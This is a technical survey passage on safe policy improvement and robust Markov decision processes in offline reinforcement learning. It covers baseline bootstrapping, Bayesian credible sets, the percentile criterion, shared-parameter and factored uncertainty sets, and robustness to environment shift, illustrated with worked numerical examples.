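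The bounds above also hold when the comparison policy $\pi^*$ is not the best one. Wang and colleagues allow any deterministic policy, and Rashidinejad and colleagues point out that the pessimistic policy performs comparably to any policy that the data cover. If $\pi^*$ is an organisation's current policy, the bound limits how much the organisation can lose by switching to the pessimistic one.

Copying the current policy is another option, and with a single state it can work very well. If the best action makes up 80 per cent of the data, then after 100 records the chance that it is not the most frequent one is at most $2\times10^{-10}$. With several states, however, copying the most frequent action can fail. Rashidinejad and colleagues construct problems with $C$ below 2 where, in a fraction $C-1$ of the cases, the data mostly show a bad action, and copying loses at least $C-1$ on average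 however much data there are. For problems where actions earn a reward but do not affect the next state, they prove that the pessimistic method's loss is at most of order $\sqrt{S(C-1)/N} + S/N$. For data from a near-perfect policy this bound falls like $1/N$, as it does for copying, and the pessimistic method can be used without knowing how good the data are.

Limiting the possible loss from a new policy does not guarantee an improvement. One way to guarantee improvement is to switch only if the new policy's robust value exceeds an upper bound on the current policy's return. This test can reject a better policy, because the two bounds usually assume different models. Suppose that each day a courier gets a shift in the city centre with an unknown probability $q$ between 0.2 and 0.8, and otherwise earns nothing. On such a shift, the usual route earns 100 euros and a new route earns 150. The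 new route's expected earnings are at least 30 euros a day and the usual route's are at most 80, so the separate bounds do not justify switching. But when both routes are compared at the same $q$, the new one earns $50q$ euros more a day on average, which is at least 10 euros.

Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow proposed in 2016 to compare both policies in the same model. Their agent looks for

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\left[\,R(\pi,P) - R(\pi_B,P)\,\right],$$

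where $\pi_B$ is the current policy, or baseline. They call this minimising the robust baseline regret. The result is never negative, since the agent can always keep $\pi_B$. If the result is positive and the set contains the true model, the new policy is better than the baseline by at least that amount. The agent can change its behaviour in states where the data are good and keep the baseline elsewhere.

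They also proved that this problem is NP-hard, even though their sets are rectangular. The adversary tries to lower one policy's return and raise the other's, but both policies may use the same state-action pair. Whether a more valuable next state helps or hurts the adversary then depends on how often each policy reaches that pair, which depends on the adversary's choices at other pairs. Their approximate algorithm treats the empirical model as exact for the baseline's actions and solves an ordinary robust problem for the rest.

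### Keeping the old policy where data are scarce

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes introduced a simpler method, safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB), in 2019. The user sets a minimum count $m$. For every state-action pair with fewer than $m$ observations, the new policy must choose the action with the same probability as the baseline policy. It distributes the remaining probability among the other actions to maximise the return in the empirical model. Suppose the baseline takes three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the third has too few observations. The new policy still takes the third action with probability 0.2, and gives the remaining 0.8 to whichever of the first two has the higher estimated value.

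A robust agent would assume the worst about the third action and probably drop it, whereas SPIBB makes no assumption about it. Both policies take that action equally often whenever they are in that state, so an error in its estimate affects them similarly and largely cancels when they are compared. The courier's new route was a safe choice for every $q$ for the same reason.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's return falls short of the baseline's by at most

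$$\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\,\ln\frac{2SA\,2^S}{\delta}}$$

minus the improvement in the empirical model, where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. A proven improvement therefore requires an estimated one that is larger than this statistical term. For 25 states, four actions, $\gamma=0.95$, $\delta=0.05$ and returns between 0 and 20, reducing the term to 1 takes a minimum count of about 131 million for each pair that the new policy is free to change. Laroche and colleagues treated $m$ as a tuning parameter in their experiments and set it far lower, so the theorem did not guarantee an improvement there.

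The factor $2^S$ comes from Weissman's bound on the whole next-state distribution. Meggendorfer and colleagues note that $L_1$ balls scale poorly with the number of successors, and that it helps to transform the model so that each state-action pair has fewer. Wienhöft and colleagues did this for SPIBB in 2023 by replacing each pair with a chain of two-outcome steps. The first step determines whether the next state is the first candidate or one of the others, the second determines whether it is the second candidate or one of the rest, and so on. The chain produces the same next states with the same probabilities, and the agent can rewrite its records to match, so the transformation is needed only in the proof.

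The number of states then affects the logarithm only through the number of two-way steps. With 25 states and four actions there are at most 2,400 such steps, and a union bound over them lowers the logarithm from 25.6 to 11.5. If the rest of the bound stays the same, the minimum count falls from 131 million to about 59 million. The saving grows with the number of states, because the old logarithm grows in proportion to $S$ and the new one only like $\ln S$. The count is still large mostly because it scales with the square of $V_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is 400 here.

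## Why these sets are too cautious, and how to make them smaller

A 95 per cent certificate may fail in up to 5 per cent of datasets. If it never fails, the uncertainty set is larger than the guarantee requires, and the agent could have certified a higher return from the same data. Sharper binomial intervals such as Clopper–Pearson remove a small part of this excess. Most of it comes from covering errors that cannot affect the policy the agent will use, or that are very unlikely to happen together.

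### Sources of excess caution

Take a problem with 50 states and two actions, $\delta = 0.05$ and 100 observations of a state-action pair. Weissman's radius is 0.919, so the adversary can lower the average next-state value by up to 46 per cent of the range between the highest and lowest values. The $L_1$ ball is this large because it has to work for every possible value function. Suppose instead that someone fixes the values of the next states before seeing the data. A one-sided Hoeffding bound on their average is then enough. With the error budget divided among the 100 pairs, the margin is

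$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(100/0.05)}{2\times 100}} = 0.195,$$

or 19.5 per cent of the range. The ball needs 556 observations of the pair to get down to this margin.

The set's guarantee also covers every policy at once. If an organisation chooses a policy before it sees the data, the smaller margin applies, because that policy's true value function is unknown but does not depend on the data. But there are $2^{50}$ policies that always take the same action in the same state, each with its own value function, and a union bound over all of them brings the margin back to 46 per cent. The agent can then choose its policy using the same data, but it will deploy only one.

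The union bound adds up the probabilities of misses as if no two ever happened together. This makes the sets only slightly larger than necessary when the data at different pairs are independent. The excess is greater with Weissman's bound, which adds up the error probabilities for almost $2^S$ groups of next states. Many of these groups differ by a single state, so their estimated probabilities tend to be wrong on the same datasets.

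Finally, a rectangular adversary can choose the worst case at every state-action pair at once. Suppose a route passes through 100 pairs once each, and the estimated value of each step has an independent, roughly normal error with a standard deviation of 1 euro. If an error probability of 0.05 is divided equally among the steps, each gets $0.05/100$, and the adversary can lower the value of each step by 3.29 euros, or 329 euros over the route. But because independent errors partly cancel, the total error has a standard deviation of only 10 euros, and a margin of 16 euros is enough for 95 per cent confidence. Of this roughly 20-fold difference, a factor of 2 comes from dividing the error probability and a factor of 10 from assuming that every step errs in the same direction.

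### When the values come from the same data

The agent cannot use the 19.5 per cent margin, because it computes its value function from the data. Suppose all next states are equally likely in the example with 50 states, and the value function is 1 for those that occurred more often than expected and 0 for the others. In a typical dataset, the observed frequencies overestimate the average of this function by 0.27, which is more than the margin of 0.195. A real value function is unlikely to follow the errors so closely, but a proof has to limit how closely it can.

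The offline methods in the previous section do this by splitting the data or by comparing the problem with a modified one. Wang and colleagues drop the requirement that their chi-square set contain the true model, and Kueffner and colleagues use a value test that bounds the average next-state value directly.

Another way is to use the order of the values, if the agent knows it in advance. An inventory manager may know, for example, that more stock is always worth more. Petrik and Russell show that the $L_1$ radius can then shrink to

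$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{S^2A}{\delta}}.$$

When the order of the next states by value is known, the only groups that matter are the best state, the best two, the best three and so on. There are fewer than $S$ of these, instead of almost $2^S$. If each group's observed frequency exceeds its true probability by at most half the radius, the adversary's distribution gives each group at most its true probability, so the average value under that distribution is no higher than the true average. In the example, the margin falls from 46 to 24 per cent. Petrik and Russell also used this set in experiments where the order was not guaranteed, to see how much a better concentration inequality could achieve.

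### Bayesian credible sets

A Bayesian guarantee removes this difficulty. It is conditional on the data, so the value function computed from them is fixed and only the model is uncertain.

The simplest Bayesian construction is a credible set. The agent chooses a prior, draws many transition models from the posterior distribution, and centres an $L_1$ ball on their mean. The radius is the smallest for which the ball contains a fraction $1-\delta/(SA)$ of the draws. The guarantee still holds for every value function and every policy, but the construction needs no concentration inequality.

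In the earlier example, the three next states occurred 3, 2 and 5 times in ten observations, and the confidence level was 90 per cent. Weissman's radius was 1.02. With a uniform prior, the credible radius is about 0.62. The table gives lower bounds on the average next-state value when the third next state is worth 1 and the others are worth 0. Each bound uses an error share of $0.1/3$.

| Method | Lower bound |
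|---|---|
| Weissman's $L_1$ ball | 0 |
| Credible $L_1$ ball | 0.15 |
| Clopper–Pearson, values fixed in advance | 0.20 |
| Posterior quantile for these values | 0.22 |

The Clopper–Pearson bound uses no prior, yet it is higher than the bound from the credible ball. Here the agent gains more from committing to one value function than from using a prior.

### Fitting the set to the value function

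Petrik and Russell use this in an algorithm called RSVF, for "robustification with sensible value functions". By the lemma behind the lower bound, the worst average next-state value has to be no higher than the true one only for the value function that the agent ends up with. But that value function depends on the uncertainty sets, and the best sets depend on the value function. RSVF deals with this circle by building up a list of value functions:

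1. Start with any value function and put it on the list.
2. For each pair and each value function $v$ on the list, compute the average next-state value $p\cdot v$ for many posterior draws of $p$. Find the level $g$ that the average exceeds with posterior probability $1-\delta/(SA)$.
3. For each pair, find the smallest $L_1$ ball that contains, for every $v$ on the list, at least one distribution whose average is $g$ or less. A linear program finds both the centre and the radius.
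4. Solve the robust problem with these balls, which gives a new policy and a new value function.
5. If the balls also meet the condition in step 3 for the new value function, stop and return the policy with its robust value. Otherwise add the new value function to the list and go back to step 2.

When the list contains only one value function, each ball shrinks to a single distribution. In the example above, this could be any distribution that gives the third state a probability of 0.22. Such a set almost certainly misses the true distribution, yet the certificate is still valid with the stated posterior probability. The guarantee covers only the returned policy, so the agent cannot use the same sets to certify another one. RSVF may also never meet its stopping condition, so Petrik and Russell suggest ending it after a chosen number of rounds and using credible sets wherever the condition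 still fails.

The first test was a single update in the simulation described earlier, with one action and five next states. The target was 95 per cent confidence, which allows a bound to exceed the true value 5 per cent of the time. The bounds from Hoeffding sets and credible sets never exceeded it. RSVF's bound exceeded it about 5 per cent of the time and was closer to the true value. Credible sets did better than Hoeffding sets even with a uniform prior, and their advantage was much larger in an inventory problem with an informative prior for demand.

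On complete decision processes, even RSVF was too cautious. In RiverSwim, a standard test problem in which an agent tries to swim along a chain of states to the far end of a river, all the robust methods had a violation rate of 0 per cent over 100 repetitions. Credible sets were only slightly better than Hoeffding sets there, while RSVF was much better than both. The violation rate was also zero in a 20-state model of a growing population. This would make sense if the remaining slack comes from dividing the budget among pairs and from the rectangular adversary, neither of which is involved in a single update.

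### What the prior costs

These gains depend on the prior, and a prior that looks neutral can be badly wrong. Suppose an action always leads to a dead end worth 0, while the other 49 states are worth 1. A uniform prior over distributions on 50 states has the same effect as one extra observation of each state. After 100 observations of the dead end, the posterior mean gives the other states a total probability of 49/150, or 0.33. With $\delta = 0.05$ and 100 pairs, the Bayesian lower bound on the average next-state value is about 0.2. The true average is 0, so the bound is wrong every time. A Hoeffding bound would correctly give 0. The agent can avoid this particular error by restricting the prior to next states it knows are possible.

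Sampling error is a smaller problem. Petrik and Russell drew 1,000 posterior samples for each state-action pair and treated the sampling error as negligible. In a problem with 20 states and two actions, a 90 per cent guarantee splits the allowed error of 10 per cent across 40 pairs, leaving 0.0025 for each. The bound for a pair then depends on the two or three lowest of its 1,000 samples.

### The percentile criterion

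Credible sets and RSVF still control the error at each pair separately. Delage and Mannor proposed in 2010 to work with the return itself. Under their percentile criterion, the agent looks for

$$\max_\pi\,\max\left\{\,y : \Pr\left[R(\pi,P)\ge y \mid D\right]\ge 1-\delta\,\right\},$$

where $P$ has its posterior distribution given the data $D$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the agent chooses the policy whose return has the highest fifth percentile over the models the data leave plausible. In the example of the 100-step route, this percentile lies 16 euros below the mean and not 329.

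Delage and Mannor proved that the problem is NP-hard. A robust decision process gives an approximation from below. If its uncertainty set contains the true model with posterior probability $1-\delta$, its robust value cannot exceed the best percentile $y$. Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019) show in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* that the robust value falls below $y$ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest span at any state-action pair, where the span is the difference between the highest and lowest average value that the pair's set allows. The set's width in the direction of the value function therefore matters more than its volume.

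Their example has three outcomes. Two give a reward of 0.25 and the third gives −1, and the posterior is roughly what one would have after seeing the first two ten times each and the third once. Most of the uncertainty is about how probability is split between the two good outcomes, which doesn't affect the return. But an ordinary $L_1$ ball has to be large enough to cover this uncertainty, and the adversary can then use the whole radius to make the bad outcome more likely. At 80 per cent confidence, the ball in a later version of the example lets the bad outcome's probability rise to 0.18, although the posterior puts it below 0.08.

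Behzadian and colleagues therefore give each next state a weight $w_i$ and limit the weighted distance $\sum_i w_i\,|p_i-\bar p_i|$, where $\bar p$ is the posterior mean. A large weight restricts how much the adversary can change that state's probability. They solve the mean model to get approximate values $z_i$, then choose weights that minimise an upper bound on the span. For this distance, those weights are proportional to $|z_i-\lambda|$ for some reference value $\lambda$. Changing the weights can leave the true model outside the set, so they then recompute the radius from the posterior draws. In the example, the guaranteed return rises from −0.06 to 0.16.

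On five test problems, the reweighted $L_1$ sets reduced the gap between the guarantee and the best return in the mean model by an average factor of 2.8. On a task of balancing a pole on a cart, the guarantee rose from 23 to 88 per cent of that return, but on an inventory problem it rose only from 3 to 10 per cent. The same paper also derives concentration inequalities for weighted distances, which need no prior. With these, the average factor was 1.6, and the guarantee on the pole task rose by only one percentage point. These inequalities assume that the weights do not depend on the data that determine the radius, so the agent should choose the weights with separate data.

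Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2024), in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do without a set altogether. They replace the minimum in the robust Bellman equation with a quantile:

$$v(s) = \max_a\, q_\alpha\!\left[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\,p\cdot v\,\right],\qquad \alpha=\frac{\delta}{S},$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the value that the bracketed quantity falls below with posterior probability $\alpha$. The budget is divided among $S$ states instead of $SA$ pairs because a fixed policy uses only one action in each state. Value iteration always converges for this equation, whereas RSVF may not stop. The result is a lower bound on the return of the computed policy with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$.

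The saving grows with the number of states, $S$. For large datasets, every credible region is provably wider than the set implicit in the quantile in at least one direction, by a factor of order $\sqrt S$. For $\alpha = 0.001$, the formula gives a factor of 1.2 with 3 states and 3.0 with 50.

They compared the methods by the fifth percentile of the policy's return over models they had held back for testing.

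| Method | RiverSwim | Inventory | Pest control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior quantile | 68.5 | 458 | −4,577 |
| Credible $L_1$ ball, reweighted | 67.9 | 454 | −5,408 |
| Credible $L_1$ ball, equal weights | 67.3 | 370 | −6,013 |
| Hoeffding set | 51.5 | 0 | −9,127 |

The differences between the three Bayesian methods on RiverSwim are within the margin of error, and on the inventory problem another baseline did slightly better, with 461. The test models came from the same posterior as the training models, so the experiment could not have revealed a bad prior.

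Sampling can also inflate these guarantees. For the example with three outcomes, Lobo and colleagues report a percentile of 0.17, compared with a guarantee of 0.025 from an equal-weight credible ball. The exact percentile is 0.153, which can be computed because the posterior of the bad outcome's probability has a simple formula. Both the 0.17 and the 0.16 from the reweighted set are slightly too high, probably because they come from a limited number of posterior draws.

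### Shared parameters

An agent can also shrink its set without a prior if it knows how the transition probabilities are related. For the Mars rover, the success probability at each position has the form $v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2$, where only the channel reliabilities $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are unknown. In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer and colleagues compute an ordinary confidence interval $[l,u]$ for each transition, then turn it into a constraint on the reliabilities, $l\le v_1\theta_1+v_2\theta_2\le u$. The reliabilities that satisfy all the constraints form a region, which contains the true values whenever all the intervals are correct.

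Suppose the rover has spent a lot of time at positions A and B and very little at C:

| Position | Success probability | Interval from the data | Interval after combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.8\,\theta_1+0.2\,\theta_2$ | 0.60 to 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.70 |
| B | $0.2\,\theta_1+0.8\,\theta_2$ | 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.50 |
| C | $0.5\,\theta_1+0.5\,\theta_2$ | 0.20 to 0.90 | 0.50 to 0.60 |

Adding the constraints for A and B shows that $\theta_1+\theta_2$ lies between 1.0 and 1.2. The success probability at C is half this sum, so the width of its interval shrinks from 0.7 to 0.1 without any new data from C.

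The set of models that the parameter region allows is not rectangular, so Schnitzer and colleagues enlarge it to a rectangular one. Their tightest enlargement lets the adversary choose a new point from the region at every state-action pair, which requires solving a linear program for each pair in every round of value iteration. A faster one computes the lowest and highest value of each success probability over the region, as in the last column of the table, and then solves an ordinary interval problem. The adversary can still choose the worst probability at every position, but only within the narrower intervals.

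The agent could also reduce the region to a separate interval for each parameter. This takes even less computation when there are few parameters, but it can produce wider intervals than the agent started with. In the example, $\theta_1$ lies between 0.63 and 0.80 and $\theta_2$ between 0.30 and 0.47. If the adversary can choose any combination of these values, the interval at A becomes 0.57 to 0.73, wider than the original.

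Their experiments used 100,000 trajectories from each of several models to compute lower and upper bounds on the value of the best policy at 99.9 per cent confidence. The baseline already pooled data from transitions with identical formulas. The table shows the smallest version of each of four problems.

| Problem | Baseline intervals | Parameter intervals | Combined intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
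| Mars rover | 0 to 0.797 | 0.177 to 0.833 | 0.488 to 0.515 |
| Aircraft | 0.670 to 0.814 | 0.618 to 0.828 | 0.719 to 0.767 |
| Betting game | 14.4 to 65.3 | 25.8 to 28.7 | 25.8 to 28.7 |
| Engagement | 38.4 to 49.3 | 16.6 to 5,422 | 39.8 to 45.0 |

The rover model has about a million transitions but only six parameters, so almost every observation gives information about the rest of the map. Combining the intervals increased the computing time on this model from 92 to 115 seconds. Letting the adversary choose a new point at every pair gave slightly tighter bounds on the aircraft problem, 0.725 to 0.761, but took eight times as long. On the rover, it exceeded the two-hour limit.

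The certificate now depends on the formulas being right. If the interval at C had been 0.65 to 0.90, no pair of reliabilities would have satisfied all three constraints, and the region would have been empty. With correct formulas, the region is empty with probability at most $\delta$, so an empty region is evidence against them, and the agent can go back to the original intervals. But the formulas can be wrong even when the region is not empty, and then the combined intervals may miss the true probabilities even though the original ones contain them.

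### Independent components

Many systems consist of parts that change independently of one another, given the current state and action. For example, in a network of ten computers that are each either working or failed, a computer's chance of working at the next step might depend only on its own state and that of one neighbour. The complete system has 1,024 states, each with up to 1,024 successors. But modelling each computer separately takes only four probabilities per computer, or 40 in all (leaving aside the administrator's actions). If 10,240 records are spread evenly, there are ten observations for each complete state but 2,560 for each of the 40 probabilities.

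*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer et al.) builds one uncertainty set for each component and divides the error budget among the components' probabilities. Finding the worst case is harder, because the probability of a joint outcome is a product. If $p$ lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and $q$ between 0.1 and 0.3, the four joint probabilities $pq$, $p(1-q)$, $(1-p)q$ and $(1-p)(1-q)$ each have their own interval. An adversary that uses these intervals separately can choose 0.18, 0.14, 0.24 and 0.44. But $pq=0.18$ requires $p=0.6$ and $q=0.3$, which makes $p(1-q)$ equal to 0.42, not 0.14.

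The exact worst case always lies at a combination of extreme points of the components' sets, but the number of combinations can grow exponentially. Schnitzer and colleagues replace each product of probabilities with linear inequalities called McCormick envelopes. For example, $p\ge0.2$ and $q\ge0.1$ imply $(p-0.2)(q-0.1)\ge0$, which gives a linear lower limit on $pq$ in terms of $p$ and $q$. The resulting set is slightly larger, so the robust value remains a lower bound. On seven test problems, this bound matched the exact robust value to the reported precision, while separate intervals for the joint probabilities gave values 8 to 36 per cent worse.

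They then measured how many trajectories each method needed to reach the same guarantee on an aircraft collision problem. A model without components needed 1,000,000, and one with components and $L_1$ balls needed 300,000. Separate intervals for the joint probabilities needed 100,000, and McCormick envelopes needed 60,000.

### How small a set can be

For one kind of guarantee, there is a precise answer to how small a set can be. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2025), in *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider the long-run average reward of a policy and a single trajectory of $T$ steps, which an unknown policy has generated. An estimate disappoints if the true average reward is lower. They require the probability of disappointment to fall at least as fast as $e^{-\rho T}$ as the trajectory grows, for a chosen $\rho>0$. They prove that, among estimates based on how often each combination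 of state, action and next state occurs, the highest that meets this requirement is the worst case over a particular set. Leaving out a term for the policy that collected the data, the set contains all transition models with

$$\sum_{s,a}\frac{n(s,a)}{T}\,D\!\left(\hat p_{s,a}\,\|\,p_{s,a}\right)\le\rho,$$

where $n(s,a)$ is the number of observations of the pair and $D$ is the relative entropy.

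The adversary has a single budget for all pairs here, so a large error at one pair leaves less for the others. In the 100-step route example, suppose $e^{-\rho T}$ is 0.05. For small errors, the relative entropy times the number of observations is about half the square of the error in standard errors, so the 100 squared errors can add up to at most 6. The adversary does the most damage by spreading them evenly, which lowers the value of the route by 24 euros, compared with 329 for the rectangular set and 16 for the exact percentile.

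However, the optimality result applies when $\rho$ stays fixed as $T$ grows. The set then never shrinks, and more data reduce the probability of failure without raising the certificate. Most users want a constant probability of failure and a certificate that improves with more data, which the theorem does not cover. The guarantee for finite data is also very weak. With three states, two actions and 10,000 steps, the proof guarantees 95 per cent confidence only if $\rho T$ is at least 344, even ignoring a constant that depends on the unknown model. At that value, the adversary can shift a single estimate by about 26 standard errors.

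The shared budget also makes the set non-rectangular, so finding the best policy is NP-hard. Li and colleagues' algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy if it can compute the worst case for each policy it tries. Their method for computing the worst case takes time exponential in the number of states and actions, but it was practical in their experiments.

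## Changed environments, continuous states and neural networks

So far, the uncertainty set has covered only sampling error, because the records came from the environment in which the policy would act. In practice, they often come from a different one. Yang, Zhang and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give the example of a hospital that derives a treatment policy from another hospital's records. A robot controller trained in a simulator has the same problem. More data reduces the sampling error but not the difference between the two environments.

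### A small set around the wrong model

Suppose a courier company has records of 10,000 days without a chain check in a flat city, with breakdowns on 10 per cent of them. Hoeffding's 95 per cent interval for the breakdown probability runs from 0.086 to 0.114, so the robust policy is never to check the chain, with a certificate of 907 euros. The company then opens in a hilly city, where the breakdown probability is 0.3 and the same policy is worth 787 euros. With a million days of records from the flat city, the certificate would be 916 euros, even further above the policy's value in the hilly city.

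The interval is correct for the flat city, but its lower bound fails in the hilly city because the policy's outcomes there follow a different distribution from the recorded ones.

Protection against such a change needs a radius that does not shrink as data accumulates. If the company believes that the breakdown probability in a new city may be up to 0.2 higher, it plans for about 0.3 and checks the chain every morning. Someone has to choose the figure of 0.2 using data from other cities or judgement, because the flat city's records cannot supply it, however many there are. The guarantee fails if the real change is larger than 0.2.

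A fixed radius also changes the agent's goal. When a set shrinks, the robust policy approaches the best policy for the true environment. With a fixed radius, the agent seeks the policy with the best worst-case return over a ball around the nominal environment, which produced the data. The agent must still estimate the centre of this ball, so sampling error remains. In the results below, $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall from the best robust value, not from the best return.

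### Combining the two kinds of uncertainty

Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use one minimisation inside another. Let $\hat{\mathcal P}$ be a confidence region for the nominal model, and let $\Phi(P)$ be the set of environments that might replace $P$. The agent looks for

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{P\in\hat{\mathcal P}}\,\min_{P'\in\Phi(P)} R(\pi,P').$$

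In the courier example, the confidence region allows breakdown probabilities up to 0.114 in the flat city, and allowing for the possible change raises this limit to 0.314. Never checking is then worth 780 euros in the worst case, so the agent checks.

If both sets are $L_1$ balls, the two minimisations reduce to one over a single ball whose radius is the sum of the two radii. The radius of $\hat{\mathcal P}$ shrinks with more data, while the radius of $\Phi$ stays fixed. The minimum is a lower bound on the return in the new environment if $\hat{\mathcal P}$ contains the nominal model and $\Phi$ allows the change that occurs. The confidence level $1-\delta$ applies only to the first of these conditions.

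Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, instead combine a fixed ball with a penalty. The ball contains all distributions whose relative entropy from the nominal one is at most $\sigma$. The agent centres it on the observed frequencies, finds the lowest average next-state value in it, and subtracts a penalty for estimation error. For $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, the penalty is

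$$b = c\,\frac{H}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(KHS/\delta)}{\hat p_{\min}\,n}},$$

with a cap of $H$. Here $\hat p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive frequency among the pair's next states, and $c$ is a sufficiently large constant.

The smallest frequency matters because the adversary can multiply the probability of rare outcomes. With $\sigma=0.1$, it can raise a failure probability of 0.01 to 0.08 and one of 0.02 to 0.11, so an estimation error of 0.01 becomes an error of 0.03 in the worst-case probability. But like the chi-square set described earlier, this kind of ball excludes any outcome that has zero probability at its centre, so it doesn't protect against changes that make new outcomes possible.

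The table shows how much data is enough, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Result | Ball for change | Data needed | Required coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | $L_1$, radius $\rho$ | $S^2A(2+\rho)^2/(\rho^2(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ samples | A simulator for every state-action pair |
| Shi and Chi | Relative entropy, radius $\sigma$ | $SC/(p_{\min}\sigma^2(1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ records, above a minimum | The best robust policy, in every environment in the ball |
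| Blanchet and colleagues | Total variation | $S^2A\,C H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes | The best robust policy, in every environment in the ball |

The coefficient $C$ is the counterpart of the concentrability coefficient from the offline setting, but it takes the worst case over all environments in the ball. The two papers define $C$ differently. In Shi and Chi's bound, $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability under the best robust policy in the nominal environment.

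Two of these bounds grow without limit as the radius goes to zero, even though the problem then becomes an ordinary one. This is probably a weakness of the proofs, since Shi and Chi's lower bound for small radii, $SC/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$, does not contain the radius. Yang and colleagues argue that a large radius can make the robust problem easier to learn than the ordinary one. Their lower bound falls as the radius grows, but their upper bound stays above the known requirement for ordinary problems, so the bounds neither prove nor disprove this.

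### States that are rare in training

A dataset that covers a policy well in the old environment may cover it badly in the new one. Suppose the agent reaches a certain state only after 20 successful transitions in a row, each with probability 0.5 in training. In training, it gets there about once in a million episodes, so its choice of action there hardly affects its return. If a change raises each probability to 0.9, the agent reaches the state in 12 per cent of episodes but has almost no data on which action to take there.

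He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, study this problem for an agent that collects its own data in the training environment. Their supremal visitation ratio measures how much more often the agent may visit a state after a change than in training. In the example, it is at least 127,000. They prove that learning can take exponentially many episodes if the ratio is unbounded. Earlier work avoided this difficulty by assuming, for instance, that there are inescapable failure states with zero reward. Under this assumption, the worst change in a total-variation ball always leads to failure, so the agent needs no data on other rare states.

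The algorithm guards against change by taking the worst case over a fixed ball around the observed frequencies. It treats estimation error optimistically, adding a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits, so the agent still explores. Its regret against the best robust policy grows more slowly than the number of episodes, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on the visitation ratio.

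### Learning which transitions are adversarial

An environment can also change while the agent is learning in it. *Reinforcement Learning in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Lim, Xu and Mannor, 2013) assumes that each state-action pair has a given uncertainty set. At some pairs, an adversary may choose new transition probabilities from the set at every visit, while at the others the probabilities are fixed but unknown. The agent sees only the next states and does not know which pairs are adversarial. If it treats them all as adversarial, it may be far too cautious.

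An agent that ignores the adversary can also do badly. In one version of their example, a safe action earns 0.5 per step. Two risky actions earn 0.6 per step while the agent tries each for $T$ steps. The agent then repeats one of them for another $T$ steps but earns only 0.25 per step. Its estimate for this action is still 0.51 at the end, because it combines records from before and after the change, including good results from a state that the other risky action also reaches. By then the agent has earned $0.05T$ less than it would have with the safe action, so its regret is proportional to $T$.

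Lim and colleagues' algorithm starts as an optimistic learner that treats all transition probabilities as fixed. For each state-action pair, it compares the total next-state value it predicted with the total value of the states that followed. If the shortfall after $n$ visits exceeds a threshold of order $H\sqrt{nS}$, where $H$ is the length of an episode, the algorithm treats the pair as adversarial from then on and plans for the worst distribution in the pair's uncertainty set. With high probability, a pair with fixed probabilities never fails this check, and an adversary can pass it only by causing little damage.

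After $m$ episodes, the regret is at most of order $SH^{3/2}\sqrt{Am}$, which matches the rate of the similar algorithm UCRL2 when there is no adversary. Regret is measured against a policy chosen with knowledge of which pairs are adversarial and planned for the worst case at those pairs. But detection is slow. With five states, three actions, episodes of ten steps and $\delta=0.05$, no pair can fail the check in its first 3,000 visits, even if the agent loses the largest possible amount on every visit. The agent also learns only where the adversary acts, so someone still has to supply the sets that limit what the adversary can do there.

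### Continuous states

All the count-based intervals depend on how often a state-action pair occurred. If the state includes a continuous quantity, such as the wear of a bicycle chain in millimetres, the exact same state almost never recurs. Each pair then has at most one observation, and its uncertainty set contains every distribution. The agent therefore needs an assumption that lets it use records from one state to learn about others.

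*Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (Ramani, 2026) studies problems in which the next state is $F(x,a,w)$, where $x$ is the current state, $a$ is the action and $w$ is a random disturbance. The function $F$ is known, and the disturbances are independent draws from one unknown distribution. In a warehouse, for example, tomorrow's stock is today's stock plus the delivery minus the demand, and only the distribution of demand is unknown. Each day's demand is equally informative about that distribution, whatever the stock was. The uncertainty set is a ball around the empirical distribution of $N$ observed disturbances.

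An $L_1$ ball is useless for continuous states because the $L_1$ distance between a continuous distribution and any finite list of observations is always 2, the maximum. Ramani's main example instead uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Under this distance, observations close to the true values count as a good approximation.

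Ramani minimises cost, so the adversary maximises expected cost. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the robust value is an upper bound on the policy's true cost from every starting state. The theorem requires a continuous $F$, a bounded and continuous cost, and compact action sets that vary continuously with the state. For the Wasserstein ball, the disturbance must also have light tails, as a normal distribution does. The radius formula has constants that depend on these tails, so the user must assume a limit on how heavy the tails are before computing a guarantee.

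For a disturbance with $m\ge3$ components, the radius shrinks like $N^{-1/m}$. Halving it takes eight times as much data with three components and 1,024 times as much with ten. With one component it takes four times as much, as it does for Hoeffding's interval.

Ramani also bounds the loss when the disturbance distribution changes before the agent uses the policy. The bound requires costs and next states to change at a limited rate as the state or the disturbance changes. The loss is at most a constant times $2\epsilon+\eta$, where $\epsilon$ is the Wasserstein radius and $\eta$ is the distance between the old and new distributions. More data reduce $\epsilon$ but not $\eta$. With a discount factor of 0.95 and costs between 0 and 1, the constant is at least 8,000. The bound is then at least 20, the highest possible total cost, even when $\eta$ is 0.0025 on a scale from 0 to 2. It is therefore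 too loose to measure the effect of most real changes.

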